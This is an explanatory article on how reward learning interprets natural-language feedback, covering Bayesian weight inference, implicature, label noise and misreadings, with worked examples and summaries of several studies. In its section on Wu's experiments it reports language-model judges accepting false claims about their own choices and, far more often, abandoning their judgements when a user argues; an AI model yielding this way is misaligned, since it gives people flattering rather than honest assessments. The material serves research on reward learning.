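# Ambiguity and misinterpretation in natural-language feedback for reward learning

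## What a person's words can show about what they want

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from what they do and say, instead of being given an objective by a programmer. Most of the evidence has come from people choosing the better of two outputs. Natural-language feedback consists of the instructions, descriptions, praise and criticism that people give in ordinary sentences, such as "book the JetBlue one", "I hate long layovers" or "the summary is fine but it buries the result". A sentence can convey far more information than a choice, but the system has to interpret it, and may do so wrongly even when the speaker is sincere and nobody has made a clerical mistake.

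### Reward functions and the evidence for them

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how much a person wants them. In a common and simple form, every outcome has features, such as price or length, the person gives each feature a weight, and the score is the weighted sum. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a flight-booking game on this form, with eight features per flight:

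R(flight) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₈φ₈

Here φ₁ to φ₈ are the flight's features and w₁ to w₈ are the traveller's weights. Each weight takes one of five values between −1 and 1.

As an example, two invented travellers, Ana and Ben, judge flights by whether the airline is JetBlue, the price and the number of stops. Price runs from 0 for the cheapest ticket to 1 for the most expensive. Ana gives JetBlue a weight of +1, price −0.5 and each stop −0.5. Ben also gives each stop −0.5, but he has no view on airlines and gives price +1 because he thinks an expensive ticket means a good seat. This is odd, though one player in the real game did write that "paying more is important".

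| Flight | Price | Stops | Ana's score | Ben's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JetBlue | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Delta | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| American | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Ana and Ben rank the three flights in the same order for different reasons. An assistant that sees only the booking cannot tell which of them it is serving, so it will choose badly for one of them when a cheap JetBlue flight is offered alongside an expensive one.

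Reward evidence is anything a person says or does that makes some reward functions more probable than others. The booking does not separate Ana from Ben, but the wording of the request might. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

P(w | sentence) ∝ P(sentence | w) × P(w)

After the listener hears a sentence, the probability of a set of weights is proportional to how likely a person with those weights was to say it, multiplied by how probable the weights were beforehand. Suppose the listener starts out treating Ana's and Ben's weights as equally likely. It estimates that Ana would say "the JetBlue flight" 80% of the time in this situation, and that Ben would say it 30% of the time and otherwise say something like "the expensive flight". On hearing "the JetBlue flight", the listener should put the probability of Ana's weights at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If it hears the same phrase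 on a second, similar screen, the probability rises to about 88%.

Lin and colleagues treat a speaker's choice between two phrases as informative because both identify the same ticket. "The JetBlue flight" shows that the airline mattered to the speaker, but not whether she likes high fares or merely put up with this one.

The inference here depends on the 80% and 30% figures, which are a small model of the speaker (researchers have built formal ones). If the figures are wrong, the calculation will assign high confidence to a wrong answer. A mismatch between the listener's model of the speaker and the speaker's real behaviour is called misspecification.

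### What comparisons teach, and what they leave out

Developers of language models usually learn rewards from comparisons. They show people two answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model, meaning a trained model that predicts how much people would approve of an output. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

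P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap makes the choice more predictable. Ana's score for JetBlue is 0.75 higher than her score for Delta, so the formula gives a probability of about 68% that she chooses JetBlue. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Since only differences count, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well, so it is also trained toward the reward model's errors.

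A comparison is easy to give but conveys at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Eight weights with five possible values each make 390,625 reward functions, and singling one out would take nineteen answers even if every question halved the candidates. Real comparisons are rarely so well chosen. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one, so a reward model can fit the answers perfectly by rewarding redness instead of size.

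Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation with cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training, and the experimenters swapped the colours at test time. A reward model trained only on comparisons ranked 98% of pairs correctly before the swap and 54% after it, which is close to chance. The researchers then attached a reason to each comparison, "the cube is larger", and trained the model to predict the preference from the part of its internal representation that lines up with that reason. Accuracy after the swap rose to 82%. That model had trained on two tasks at once, so the fairer baseline is a two-task model without reasons, which reached 60%. Supplying the reasons was not enough by itself, since a simpler method that used them as an extra training signal reached only 62%. A program wrote the reasons, all of which were true, and the researchers acknowledge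 that people's explanations may be noisier.

A sentence can name the reason for a choice. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) takes a related approach in which people watch two robot runs, describe in their own words how the runs differ, and say which is better in each respect. Language can also describe things that are absent, while comparisons cover only what is on the screen. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) use the example of mushroom foraging, where a learner is much better off being told which kinds are poisonous than tasting them.

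Other evidence is still useful alongside language. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to establish which features matter and demonstrations to establish how much each one matters. This division seems sensible, since people readily say that they care about price but seldom say how many dollars they would pay to avoid an hour's delay. Written critiques are also harder to collect, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models. Lambert calls them a richer signal but reports that practitioners do not often use them extensively.

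### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

People call almost any unclear remark "ambiguous", but different kinds of unclarity require different responses from the listener. An ambiguous expression has two or more distinct meanings, and the listener has to choose one. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give the example of "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague expression has a single meaning with no exact boundary, so the listener has to decide about borderline cases. Their example is "tall", which everybody understands even though tallness doesn't begin at any particular height. An underspecified sentence has a clear meaning but omits a detail. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says they will visit "one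 of my sisters". None of those words has a double meaning, but the listener does not know which city the speaker will visit.

A real request can be ambiguous, vague and incomplete at once. For example, a player in the flight game wrote "one stop that is short". This is ambiguous because "short" could describe the wait at the stop or the whole journey. It is also vague, since "short" doesn't specify a length of time on either reading, and incomplete, since it doesn't mention airline or price.

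Silence of that last kind is hard to interpret, because people leave things out for different reasons. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish true indifference, where any outcome will do, from cases in which the speaker has a preference and expects the listener to supply it. The speaker may have something definite in mind and rely on shared knowledge, may trust the listener's judgement, or may not yet have realised that they care. If a speaker doesn't mention price, a listener who gives it a weight of zero is right only if the speaker is indifferent to it.

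The effect of a gap in a person's instructions depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks whose goal, background or constraints were absent or ambiguous. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because many agents stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0. The second result is more worrying for learning from feedback, because a finished task gives the user no obvious sign that the agent broke a constraint. Missing information also reduced success more than ambiguous information did.

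### What people convey without saying it

Even a sentence with one clear meaning can convey more than that meaning. Suppose Alice says, "I ate some of the cookies." On a literal reading, which uses only the conventional meaning of the words, this is true whether she ate one cookie or all of them. But most people take her to mean that some are left. "Not all" is an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it.

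The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained such inferences by supposing that conversation is cooperative and that speakers generally follow certain maxims. The maxim of quantity is to make one's contribution "as informative as is required", and the maxim of relation is to "be relevant". If Alice had eaten all the cookies, saying "all" would have been more informative and no harder than saying "some", so by the maxim of quantity her choice of "some" suggests that she did not eat them all. The maxim of relation explains what a driver infers when he says he is out of petrol and is told that there is a garage round the corner. He infers that the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, because otherwise the reply would be pointless.

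In a pragmatic reading, the listener considers why the speaker chose these words over others, and Bayes' rule describes this well. Suppose there were four cookies, and the listener thinks it equally likely that Alice ate one, two, three or four. If the listener reads "some" literally, the chance that she ate all four stays at one in four. Suppose instead the listener assumes that someone who had eaten all four would say "all" four times out of five and "some" otherwise, and that anyone who had eaten fewer would say "some". The chance then drops to one in sixteen. It should stay above zero because a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as in "I ate some of the cookies. In fact, I ate all of them."

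Feedback often implies things it doesn't say. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy job in a letter that praises only his command of English and his regular attendance. Any reader understands that the pupil is bad at philosophy. A system that took the letter literally would record two positive facts and might learn to value attendance. Similarly, a user whose only comment on a draft report is that the headings look nice suggests that the rest is not good.

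The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives reasons to be cautious about such inferences. A person who is asked whether all athletes smoke and answers "Some athletes smoke" may be conveying only that they do not know about the rest. A speaker's choice of a less informative statement also does not show which more informative one they mean to deny. "Several athletes smoke" is also more informative than "some athletes smoke", yet hardly anyone who says "some" means to deny "several". Listeners can infer "not all" from "some" because they already know that "all" is the alternative people have in mind. A machine listener also needs to know which alternatives the particular speaker has in mind. Sumers and colleagues note the general risk that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong inferences about them.

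### Four places where an error can enter

Suppose Ana wrote the earlier phrase "one stop that is short" when her screen showed three flights at the same price: one with a single stop and a fifty-minute wait, one with a single stop and a five-hour wait, and one with two stops.

The first possible error is in Ana's own idea of what she wants. She believes that she minds waiting in airports. After a few more trips, she may discover that she minds arriving after midnight, and that long waits were just the usual cause. Her sentence would then be an honest report of a mistaken belief. Wagner and colleagues use the term latent preferences for preferences like this, which people discover through trial and error. The flight game excludes this error by design, because the experimenters gave each player a set of weights to act on. Good results in the game are therefore not evidence about speakers who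 are unsure what they want.

A person's choice of words can also leave out what they want. Ana cares about price, but she had no reason to mention it because the three fares were equal. Saying more would not have solved the problem. Lin and colleagues found that even players who tried to describe their whole reward function left the trade-offs unclear. One wrote of preferring Delta "if affordable", without saying what counts as affordable. Wagner and colleagues model this loss mathematically, treating a request as a chain from the result a person envisions, to the task, to the words, to what the system produces. If each link depends only on the one before it, information about the original idea can shrink along the chain but never grow. If Ana's words don't reflect a preference at all, the listener can only guess at it from what travellers in general tend to want.

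The listener's own mistakes begin with grounding, the linking of words to the actions, objects or features they refer to. The system has to link "short" to something it can measure. If it picks total journey time, it may book the flight with the five-hour wait if the flying time is low enough. If its list of features doesn't include waiting time, it cannot ground the word correctly. Sumers and colleagues assume in their model that speaker and listener share the same groundings, and leave grounding to future work, so their results do not measure this source of error.

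Last, the listener has to generalise by deciding the scope of Ana's words, the set of situations to which she meant them to apply. Suppose it understood everything so far and booked the flight with the fifty-minute wait. Her next search turns up a nonstop flight. If the listener has stored a preference for exactly one stop, it will reject the nonstop flight, although Ana asked for one stop only because the alternative was two. She had no reason to complain after the first booking, because it was the right flight, so the error went unnoticed.

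## How misread words differ from wrong labels

An assistant that misreads Ana's feedback and stores "exactly one stop" as her preference will reject nonstop flights on every later trip. If Ana clicks the wrong flight when comparing two, the harm is smaller, because her later comparisons will probably outweigh the mistake. A wrong click is an example of label noise, which means errors in recorded judgements.

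### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The set may be explicit, like two robot motions on a screen. It may also be implicit, as when somebody switches a robot off and could have left it running. Rewards attach to behaviour, and a sentence or a button press is not robot behaviour, so the formalism needs a grounding function, written ψ, that maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. A person with reward function R then chooses option c with probability

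P(c | R) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β is the precision of the choice. If one option leads to a reward of 1 and the only other option to a reward of 0, a person with a β of 0 picks at random, a person with a β of 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, and a person with a β of 3 does so 95% of the time. Jeon and colleagues call feedback that fits this formula a reward-rational choice, and the listener learns from it with Bayes' rule.

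The Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons is the special case of the general formula with two options, a β of 1 and a grounding function that leaves each option as it is. Pressing the off switch maps to a motion that stops where the robot now stands, and leaving it alone maps to the rest of the planned motion, so a press is evidence that stopping has a higher reward than continuing. A sentence maps to all the behaviours consistent with it, and the general formula uses their average reward. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but somebody who wanted the robot to stand still would have said that instead. The formula accounts for this by weighing each sentence against the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues point out that this makes it equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard model of pragmatic reading.

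A listener can be wrong about β, ψ or the set of options. Mistakes about the options are a particular risk with language, because the listener does not see which other sentences the speaker considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a misspecified model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### What more data does to each error

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 20% of the labels then flip at random. Out of 100 labels, 64 are votes for A that survived and 4 are votes for B that flipped, so 68% still favour A. The ranking survives, and it would survive any flip rate below one half. The odds in favour of A fall from 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1, which for this pair has the same effect as cutting β by almost half. (Uniform flips are not quite the same thing as a low β. A person with a low β errs mostly on close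 calls, while uniform flips hit obvious cases just as often.)

Collecting more labels compensates for the wrong ones. With nine labels at 68%, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time, and with a hundred it is wrong less than once in ten thousand. Reaching the same confidence as with clean data takes roughly four times as many labels. A developer who knows the flip rate can recover the original figure, since (0.68 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.8. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β, which means assuming too little noise, is particularly harmful to the inferred reward, and that estimating β from the feedback helps to avoid this.

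A misreading leaves β alone and gives the listener the wrong ψ. Suppose a user often tells a writing assistant that its drafts are "too long", and means that they repeat themselves. The user has no objection to length as such, so the true weight on length is 0. The assistant takes each remark as a measurement of that weight, centred on −1 with random noise of standard deviation 1. After 100 remarks its estimate is −1, with a standard error of 1/√100, or 0.1. The true value lies ten standard errors away. After 10,000 remarks the estimate is still −1 and the standard error is 0.01. The expected squared error is

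1² + 1²/n

where n is the number of remarks. More data shrinks the second term, which comes from noise, and leaves the first, which comes from the misreading.

The assistant will then rank some drafts backwards. In this example, the user gives repetition a weight of −1 and length a weight of 0, but the assistant swaps the two weights.

| Draft | Length | Repetition | User's score | Assistant's score |
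| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough report | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Short note that repeats itself | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

The error won't show in most drafts, because repetitive writing also tends to be long. It could even reinforce itself, because if the assistant shortens a draft by cutting substance but not repetition, the user may well complain again that the draft is too long.

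False confidence also makes the assistant slow to learn from better evidence. Suppose that after the 100 misread remarks, it correctly reads 20 equally noisy ones, which on their own would give a weight of 0 on length. Pooling all 120 moves the estimate only from −1 to −0.83.

### Labels that are wrong in the same direction

The arithmetic above compares random label errors with a consistent misreading, which makes language look worse than it should, because labels can also mislead consistently. Hwang and colleagues labelled every comparison correctly in their cube experiments, so there was no label noise to average away, but the reward model still learned colour in place of size. When the model had to work from camera images, its accuracy in the picking task after the colour swap was 16.7%, far worse than guessing. In the version without images, the researchers raised the number of comparisons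 per task from 200 to 2,000. The model trained without reasons and the simpler method that used reasons only as an extra training signal both gained little and soon plateaued, while the model that predicted each preference from its stated reason kept improving and reached 91.3%.

A misread word can also affect labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that when a developer asks for the more "helpful" answer, one annotator may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Each may be perfectly consistent, so asking them the same question twice won't reveal the problem. The paper's data instead concern annotators who answer inconsistently. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Random errors would largely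 have cancelled out, so this suggests that the inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction.

The effect of a wrong label also depends on which comparison it falls on. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots from comparisons and corrupted the same share of labels in several ways. In a running task with 40% of labels wrong, the robot's final score was 309 when the flips were random, 270 when they were concentrated on pairs of very similar motions, and 2 when they were concentrated on pairs to which the reward model currently gave almost equal scores. In a walking task with 30% of labels wrong, however, the robot scored higher when the flips were concentrated on these almost equally scored pairs (498) than when they were random (363). Results varied widely between the five runs in each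 setting.

Li and colleagues used a training method that filters or corrects suspicious labels. It was designed for random flips and often failed on structured ones. In 94% of cases in the running task, it was not the best of the four methods tested, although the other three had no explicit defence against noise.

In an extreme case from the same work, the error rate alone was a poor guide to how well a system would learn. The researchers had a small vision-language model compare pairs of images from a pole-balancing task, and it got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong. The system trained on its judgements still learned fairly well, scoring −201, where 0 would be perfect. With the same share of labels flipped at random, the score was −2,237. The model had erred mostly on images that looked almost alike, where a wrong choice does little harm.

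### People who defend a choice they did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if their choice was swapped. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked the participant to justify it in writing. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

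The result shows that people are poor at catching errors in their own records, at least when they see one answer at a time and no longer have the other beside it. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary annotation system would already have recorded the right answer. Annotation tools also often keep both answers on the screen, which might make a swap easier to notice. Some participants may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since 40% showed some form of awareness of the manipulation.

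The written justifications matter more for learning from language. Wu used language models to sort them by which answer they described, and checked the results by hand.

| What the justification contained | Number of 200 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details of the answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
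| General praise that would fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

In one swap, a participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". A listener could interpret every word of that praise correctly and still learn a false reason for the choice. Psychologists documented such mistaken reasons decades ago. Hwang and colleagues' method, which fits each preference to its stated reason, would be vulnerable to them.

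However, in 43.5% of the swaps in the table, the participant either objected or described the answer they had really chosen. If the stored label had been wrong in those cases, the text would have contained evidence of the error that the label alone would lack.

Wu then ran a similar test on fifteen language models, which developers sometimes use as judges in place of people. After each model chose between two answers and explained its choice, the experimenter calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. When the first reply contained only the choice and no reasoning, acceptance rose significantly for four models, in one case from 1.5% to 51.7%. For those four, the written reasoning had exposed the false claim. Models were also more likely to accept the claim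 when their original preference was weak.

Models accepted the other answer much more often under open disagreement than under misattribution. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but argued for the other answer and asked it to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across the thirteen models that received the test in its intended form. Most of the fifteen models in the experiment are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current judges, but the experiment does show that remembering a choice and standing by it are separate abilities.

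### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

In a third experiment, Wu deliberately corrupted labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons between AI answers, then used it to train two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The main measure was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Randomly flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, while the larger model required 32.6%.

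These figures are consistent with random flips. If people prefer one answer to another 80 to 20, flipping 22% of the labels changes the odds from 4:1 to 2:1. This halves the score gap under the Bradley–Terry formula but doesn't change which answer ranks higher. So the small model's accuracy on unseen comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped. A developer who tracked only accuracy would notice little wrong. Statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but they required either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and developers usually have neither.

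The weaker signal did affect which answers the reward models selected. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answer that each damaged reward model scored highest, and scored that answer with a reward model trained on the undamaged labels. Selecting with the undamaged model improved the score by 0.335 over a random answer. With half the labels flipped, the improvement was effectively zero, although the damaged model's own scores for the selected answers rose steadily as the number of candidates increased. The damaged model's scores tended to rise with answer length (rank correlation 0.39), so random label errors had left it with a systematic preference that nobody had expressed. Full training against the reward model could cause greater damage than this simpler test.

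Wu also flipped 30% of labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the widest margins left the signal largely intact, but flipping those with the narrowest nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the small model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as the 44% it reversed when half of all labels were flipped at random. This is a serious problem if real errors cluster on pairs with narrow margins. Wu's evidence that they do is that the language-model judges accepted misattribution more readily when their preference was weak.

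This result differs from the pole-balancing case, where errors on hard comparisons did little harm. The likely reason is that those comparisons were between nearly identical images, so the system had little to learn from them. Flights can differ and still have nearly equal value to the user. Ana may value a cheap flight with one stop and a more expensive nonstop flight almost equally, but her choice between them shows how much she would pay to avoid a stop. Reversing that label teaches the system the wrong trade-off.

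### Errors that can be read and corrected

Labels as well as language can therefore produce systematic error, but language also provides a record that a person can inspect. Nobody can tell from a single click whether a reward model has attributed the choice to size or colour. An assistant that has learned "prefers shorter drafts" can check this with the user, who can reply that the problem is repetition.

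Correcting a flipped label fixes one data point, but if the assistant learns from that one reply that this user means "repetitive" by "too long", it can reinterpret all 100 earlier remarks. The estimate of −1, with its standard error of 0.1, then applies to repetition instead of length, and the weight on length is unknown again. This works only if the assistant has kept the user's original words, because it cannot tell from the inferred weight alone which remarks to reinterpret.

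People don't have to explain every judgement for this to help. When Hwang and colleagues attached reasons to only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy after the colour swap was 78.3%, close to the 82% they reached with a reason for every comparison. Using sixteen different phrasings of the reason, including "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked", raised accuracy to 86.7%, though every reason was again true.

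Reading the record has limits. In Wu's experiment, 35.5% of the justifications were too general to point to either answer, and 21% would have supported the wrong one. Asking people to confirm an interpretation also gives less protection than it seems to if they readily defend choices they never made. Wu did not test this, so it is unknown how often people would accept a wrong interpretation. A question that contrasts two readings, such as "shorter, or less repetitive?", at least shows them the alternative again.

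### Language compared with demonstrations and ratings

A demonstration also avoids much of the grounding problem, since its grounding function in the reward-rational formalism leaves the behaviour unchanged. Experiments with people show the benefits and drawbacks of demonstrations. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired 416 people as teachers and learners in a game about collecting coloured shapes. Some shapes earned a point and others lost one, according to a hidden rule based on colour, shape and fill. The teacher could see the values and taught the rule over ten rounds, either through chat messages or by playing the level while the learner watched.

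Watching the teacher and receiving messages both worked for a simple rule, such as "blue is good". As the rules became more complex, learners who received messages understood the rules better than learners who watched. Those who watched tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one. If a teacher collects mostly triangles, a learner who is watching has to guess whether triangles are good in general or only when they are pink and filled, but the teacher can state the combination in a message.

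A second experiment, with 568 people, hid the objects' colours, shapes and fills from some teachers, who could still see which objects were valuable. Their demonstrations worked as well as before, because teachers can play for the highest score without a shared way to describe the objects. Their messages became much less effective. These teachers wrote remarks such as "first 3 positive", and they wrote more text but conveyed less. Even with simple rules, their pairs scored lower using messages than using demonstrations.

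An earlier version of the game puts numbers on the loss. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, reported these average scores:

| Teaching method | Teacher sees the learner's view | Teacher sees only the values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

Learners with no teacher averaged 59, so messages barely helped without a shared view. Players who could see the values directly averaged 168. With a shared view, learners scored about the same from messages as from demonstrations but learned different things. Only those who received messages gave enough weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles, while those who watched demonstrations acquired a broader, vaguer preference for circles. Precision also had a drawback, because many of the teachers who wrote messages named the best objects at once and mentioned only later,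 if at all, that triangles were worthless.

These experiments provide more evidence about missing common ground than about misreading. The teachers who could not see the features had no words for them, whereas the user who says "too long" has a word, but the assistant attaches it to the wrong feature. Language can also do more in conversation than it could in these games, where messages went one way and a learner could not ask what a teacher meant, which is the main way to correct a misreading.

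*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern in a simulation where neural networks taught each other. The networks did better with demonstrations on easy tasks and with language on hard ones. Language also held up better when the teacher was not very competent.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. The tests covered ten environments, mostly robot movement and driving. The two descriptive kinds generally produced the best results, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. When the researchers added noise, the rewards learned from descriptions stayed closer to the true rewards than those learned from ratings and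 comparisons.

The descriptions in this study contained no words, so the result is limited evidence about language. A program grouped similar situations and actions into clusters and scored each cluster by its average true reward. The learner therefore received information about a whole class of situations without having to work out which situations a description referred to, and the added noise was random. The study supports the idea that general statements are valuable once the listener understands them, but it does not measure the effect of misunderstanding them. Metz and colleagues note that collecting descriptive feedback from real people is difficult.

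These methods have different strengths, which is a reason to combine them. The 2020 study by Sumers and colleagues suggests starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour, then giving specific corrections in words. Jeon and colleagues found a similar order for feedback without language. Demonstrations were the most informative while the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. A single example could also teach the writing assistant something that more complaints could not. If the user who keeps saying "too long" hands over a long report and calls it exactly right, the assistant has good reason to doubt that length was the problem.

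## Sorting feedback by what it is about

Before a listener can learn from a sentence, it has to work out what the sentence is about. If Ana says "good job" after an assistant books her a flight, she is judging the booking. "You should have taken the Delta flight" is about a booking the assistant didn't make, and "I hate long layovers" is about layovers in general. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) built a learner around this distinction and tested it with people who could write whatever they liked.

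### Evaluative, imperative and descriptive feedback

In a shape-collecting game like those described above, the learner steered a robot to collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The teacher, who alone could see the points, sent chat messages after each round. Sumers and colleagues sort these messages into three forms. In evaluative feedback, the teacher judges what the learner did, as in "good job". In imperative feedback, the teacher names something the learner should or shouldn't have done, as in "top left would have been better". In descriptive feedback, the teacher describes the objects' features, as in "I think Yellow is bad".

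The form of a message determines which features get credit. In a made-up round, the robot has collected a pink square and a yellow circle, and has left three blue squares and two pink triangles in the top left corner. The three messages below are equally positive in tone.

| Message | Form | Where the credit goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Good job" | Evaluative | Half to pink squares, half to yellow circles |
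| "Top left would have been better" | Imperative | 60% to blue squares, 40% to pink triangles |
| "Pink squares are good" | Descriptive | All to pink squares |

"Good job" raises the estimated reward for yellow circles as much as for pink squares, even if the teacher was pleased only about the squares. Mistaking one form of feedback for another does more harm. A listener that treated "top left would have been better" as evaluative feedback would read "better" as praise and credit the objects the teacher was unhappy about.

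Even when the learner recognises a message as imperative, this scheme interprets it too positively. The teacher said only that the top left corner was better than what the robot did, which could be true even if the corner were full of slightly bad objects, but the learner treats the message as praise for the corner.

### From tone to weights

To measure tone, the learner uses VADER, an off-the-shelf program designed for social media that scores text from −1 to 1. Sumers and colleagues multiplied the scores by 30, so "Keep it up excellent" scores +17 and "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16. A classifier trained on 685 hand-labelled messages identifies each message's form. Simple word searches then find the target, for example by treating "magenta" and "violet" as pink and matching phrases like "top left" to a corner.

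The learner now has a number for the tone and a list of features that the message is about. It assumes that the two are related by

tone = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise

where each f is a feature's share of the credit, as in the table, and each w is the unknown weight the teacher gives that feature. This is a linear regression. A statistician might regress house prices on floor area and location to find out what each is worth, and here the learner regresses the teacher's tone on the features under discussion.

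The regression is Bayesian, so the learner starts with a belief about each weight and revises it after every message. The starting belief is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 25. Its standard deviation is 5, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10. The noise has a variance of 0.5. One real message, "The light-blue squares are high valued", scored +13 and concerned a single feature. The update is easiest to do in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance:

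new precision = 1/25 + 1/0.5 = 2.04

new mean = (0/25 + 13/0.5) / 2.04 ≈ 12.7

new standard deviation = √(1/2.04) ≈ 0.7

One sentence has taken the learner from knowing nothing about blue squares to being nearly certain of their value. The learner's estimate is above 10, the most any object can be worth, because tone and points are measured on different scales. If the teacher was being sarcastic, or the word search picked out the wrong shape, the learner is just as certain of something false. Its estimate is eighteen standard deviations from zero after one remark, while the writing assistant that misread "too long" needed 100 remarks to end up ten standard errors from the truth.

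Contradictory feedback doesn't make the learner less certain either. Suppose the next message about blue squares scores −13. The mean returns to 0 and the standard deviation falls to 0.5. The learner is now more certain than before, and it has concluded that blue squares are worth nothing, which neither message suggested. Another −13 would move the mean only to −4.3. In this kind of update, the uncertainty depends on how many messages have arrived and how noisy the learner assumes they are, not on whether they agree. Sumers and colleagues chose the noise variance by searching over a range of settings, so it doesn't measure how reliably people's words express what they want.

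Evaluative feedback leaves more uncertainty about individual features. If "good job" in the invented round scores +13, the estimates for pink squares and yellow circles both rise to 12.5, but each keeps a standard deviation of 3.6. The learner has a precise estimate of their average but not of each value, and later rounds with other objects can separate the two. A misread description is harder to correct because it concentrates all the certainty on one feature.

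### What "pink circles" means on its own

Teachers often wrote just "pink circles" or "top left". VADER scores these phrases 0 because they contain no positive or negative words. The literal learner uses only this explicit tone, so by the formula above it learns from "pink circles" that pink circles are worth 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7, rather than learning nothing. If an earlier message had already brought its estimate to 12.7, a teacher who repeated the recommendation as just "pink circles" would cut the estimate to 6.4.

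Sumers and colleagues built a second, pragmatic learner with two extra rules based on Grice's maxims. People tend to be brief, so if a message names something in a neutral tone, the learner treats the tone as +15. The estimate from "Pink circles" is then 14.7 instead of 0. People also tend to mention what matters, so after each update the learner does another, with a tone of −30, for all the features left out of the message. This gradually lowers the weights of those features.

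The learner applies these as fixed rules of thumb, whereas recursive models of speaker and listener work out what a teacher with different preferences would have said. The rules suit a game in which the teacher's job is to point the robot at good objects. In other settings, a bare mention may well be a complaint, as when an editor returns a draft with only the comment "second paragraph". The rule about omissions would also have misled Ana's assistant, since she left out price only because the three fares were equal.

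### How the learners did with real teachers

The first experiment paired 208 people recruited online into 104 teams, each with a human teacher and a human learner, who played ten rounds together. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to collect objects, enough to reach one of four corners, and the teacher then had unlimited time to write feedback. According to the classifier, 63% of rounds contained evaluative feedback, 34% descriptive and 6% imperative, with some rounds containing more than one form. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to simple evaluations as their partners improved, but they returned to descriptions when learners did badly on the sixth level.

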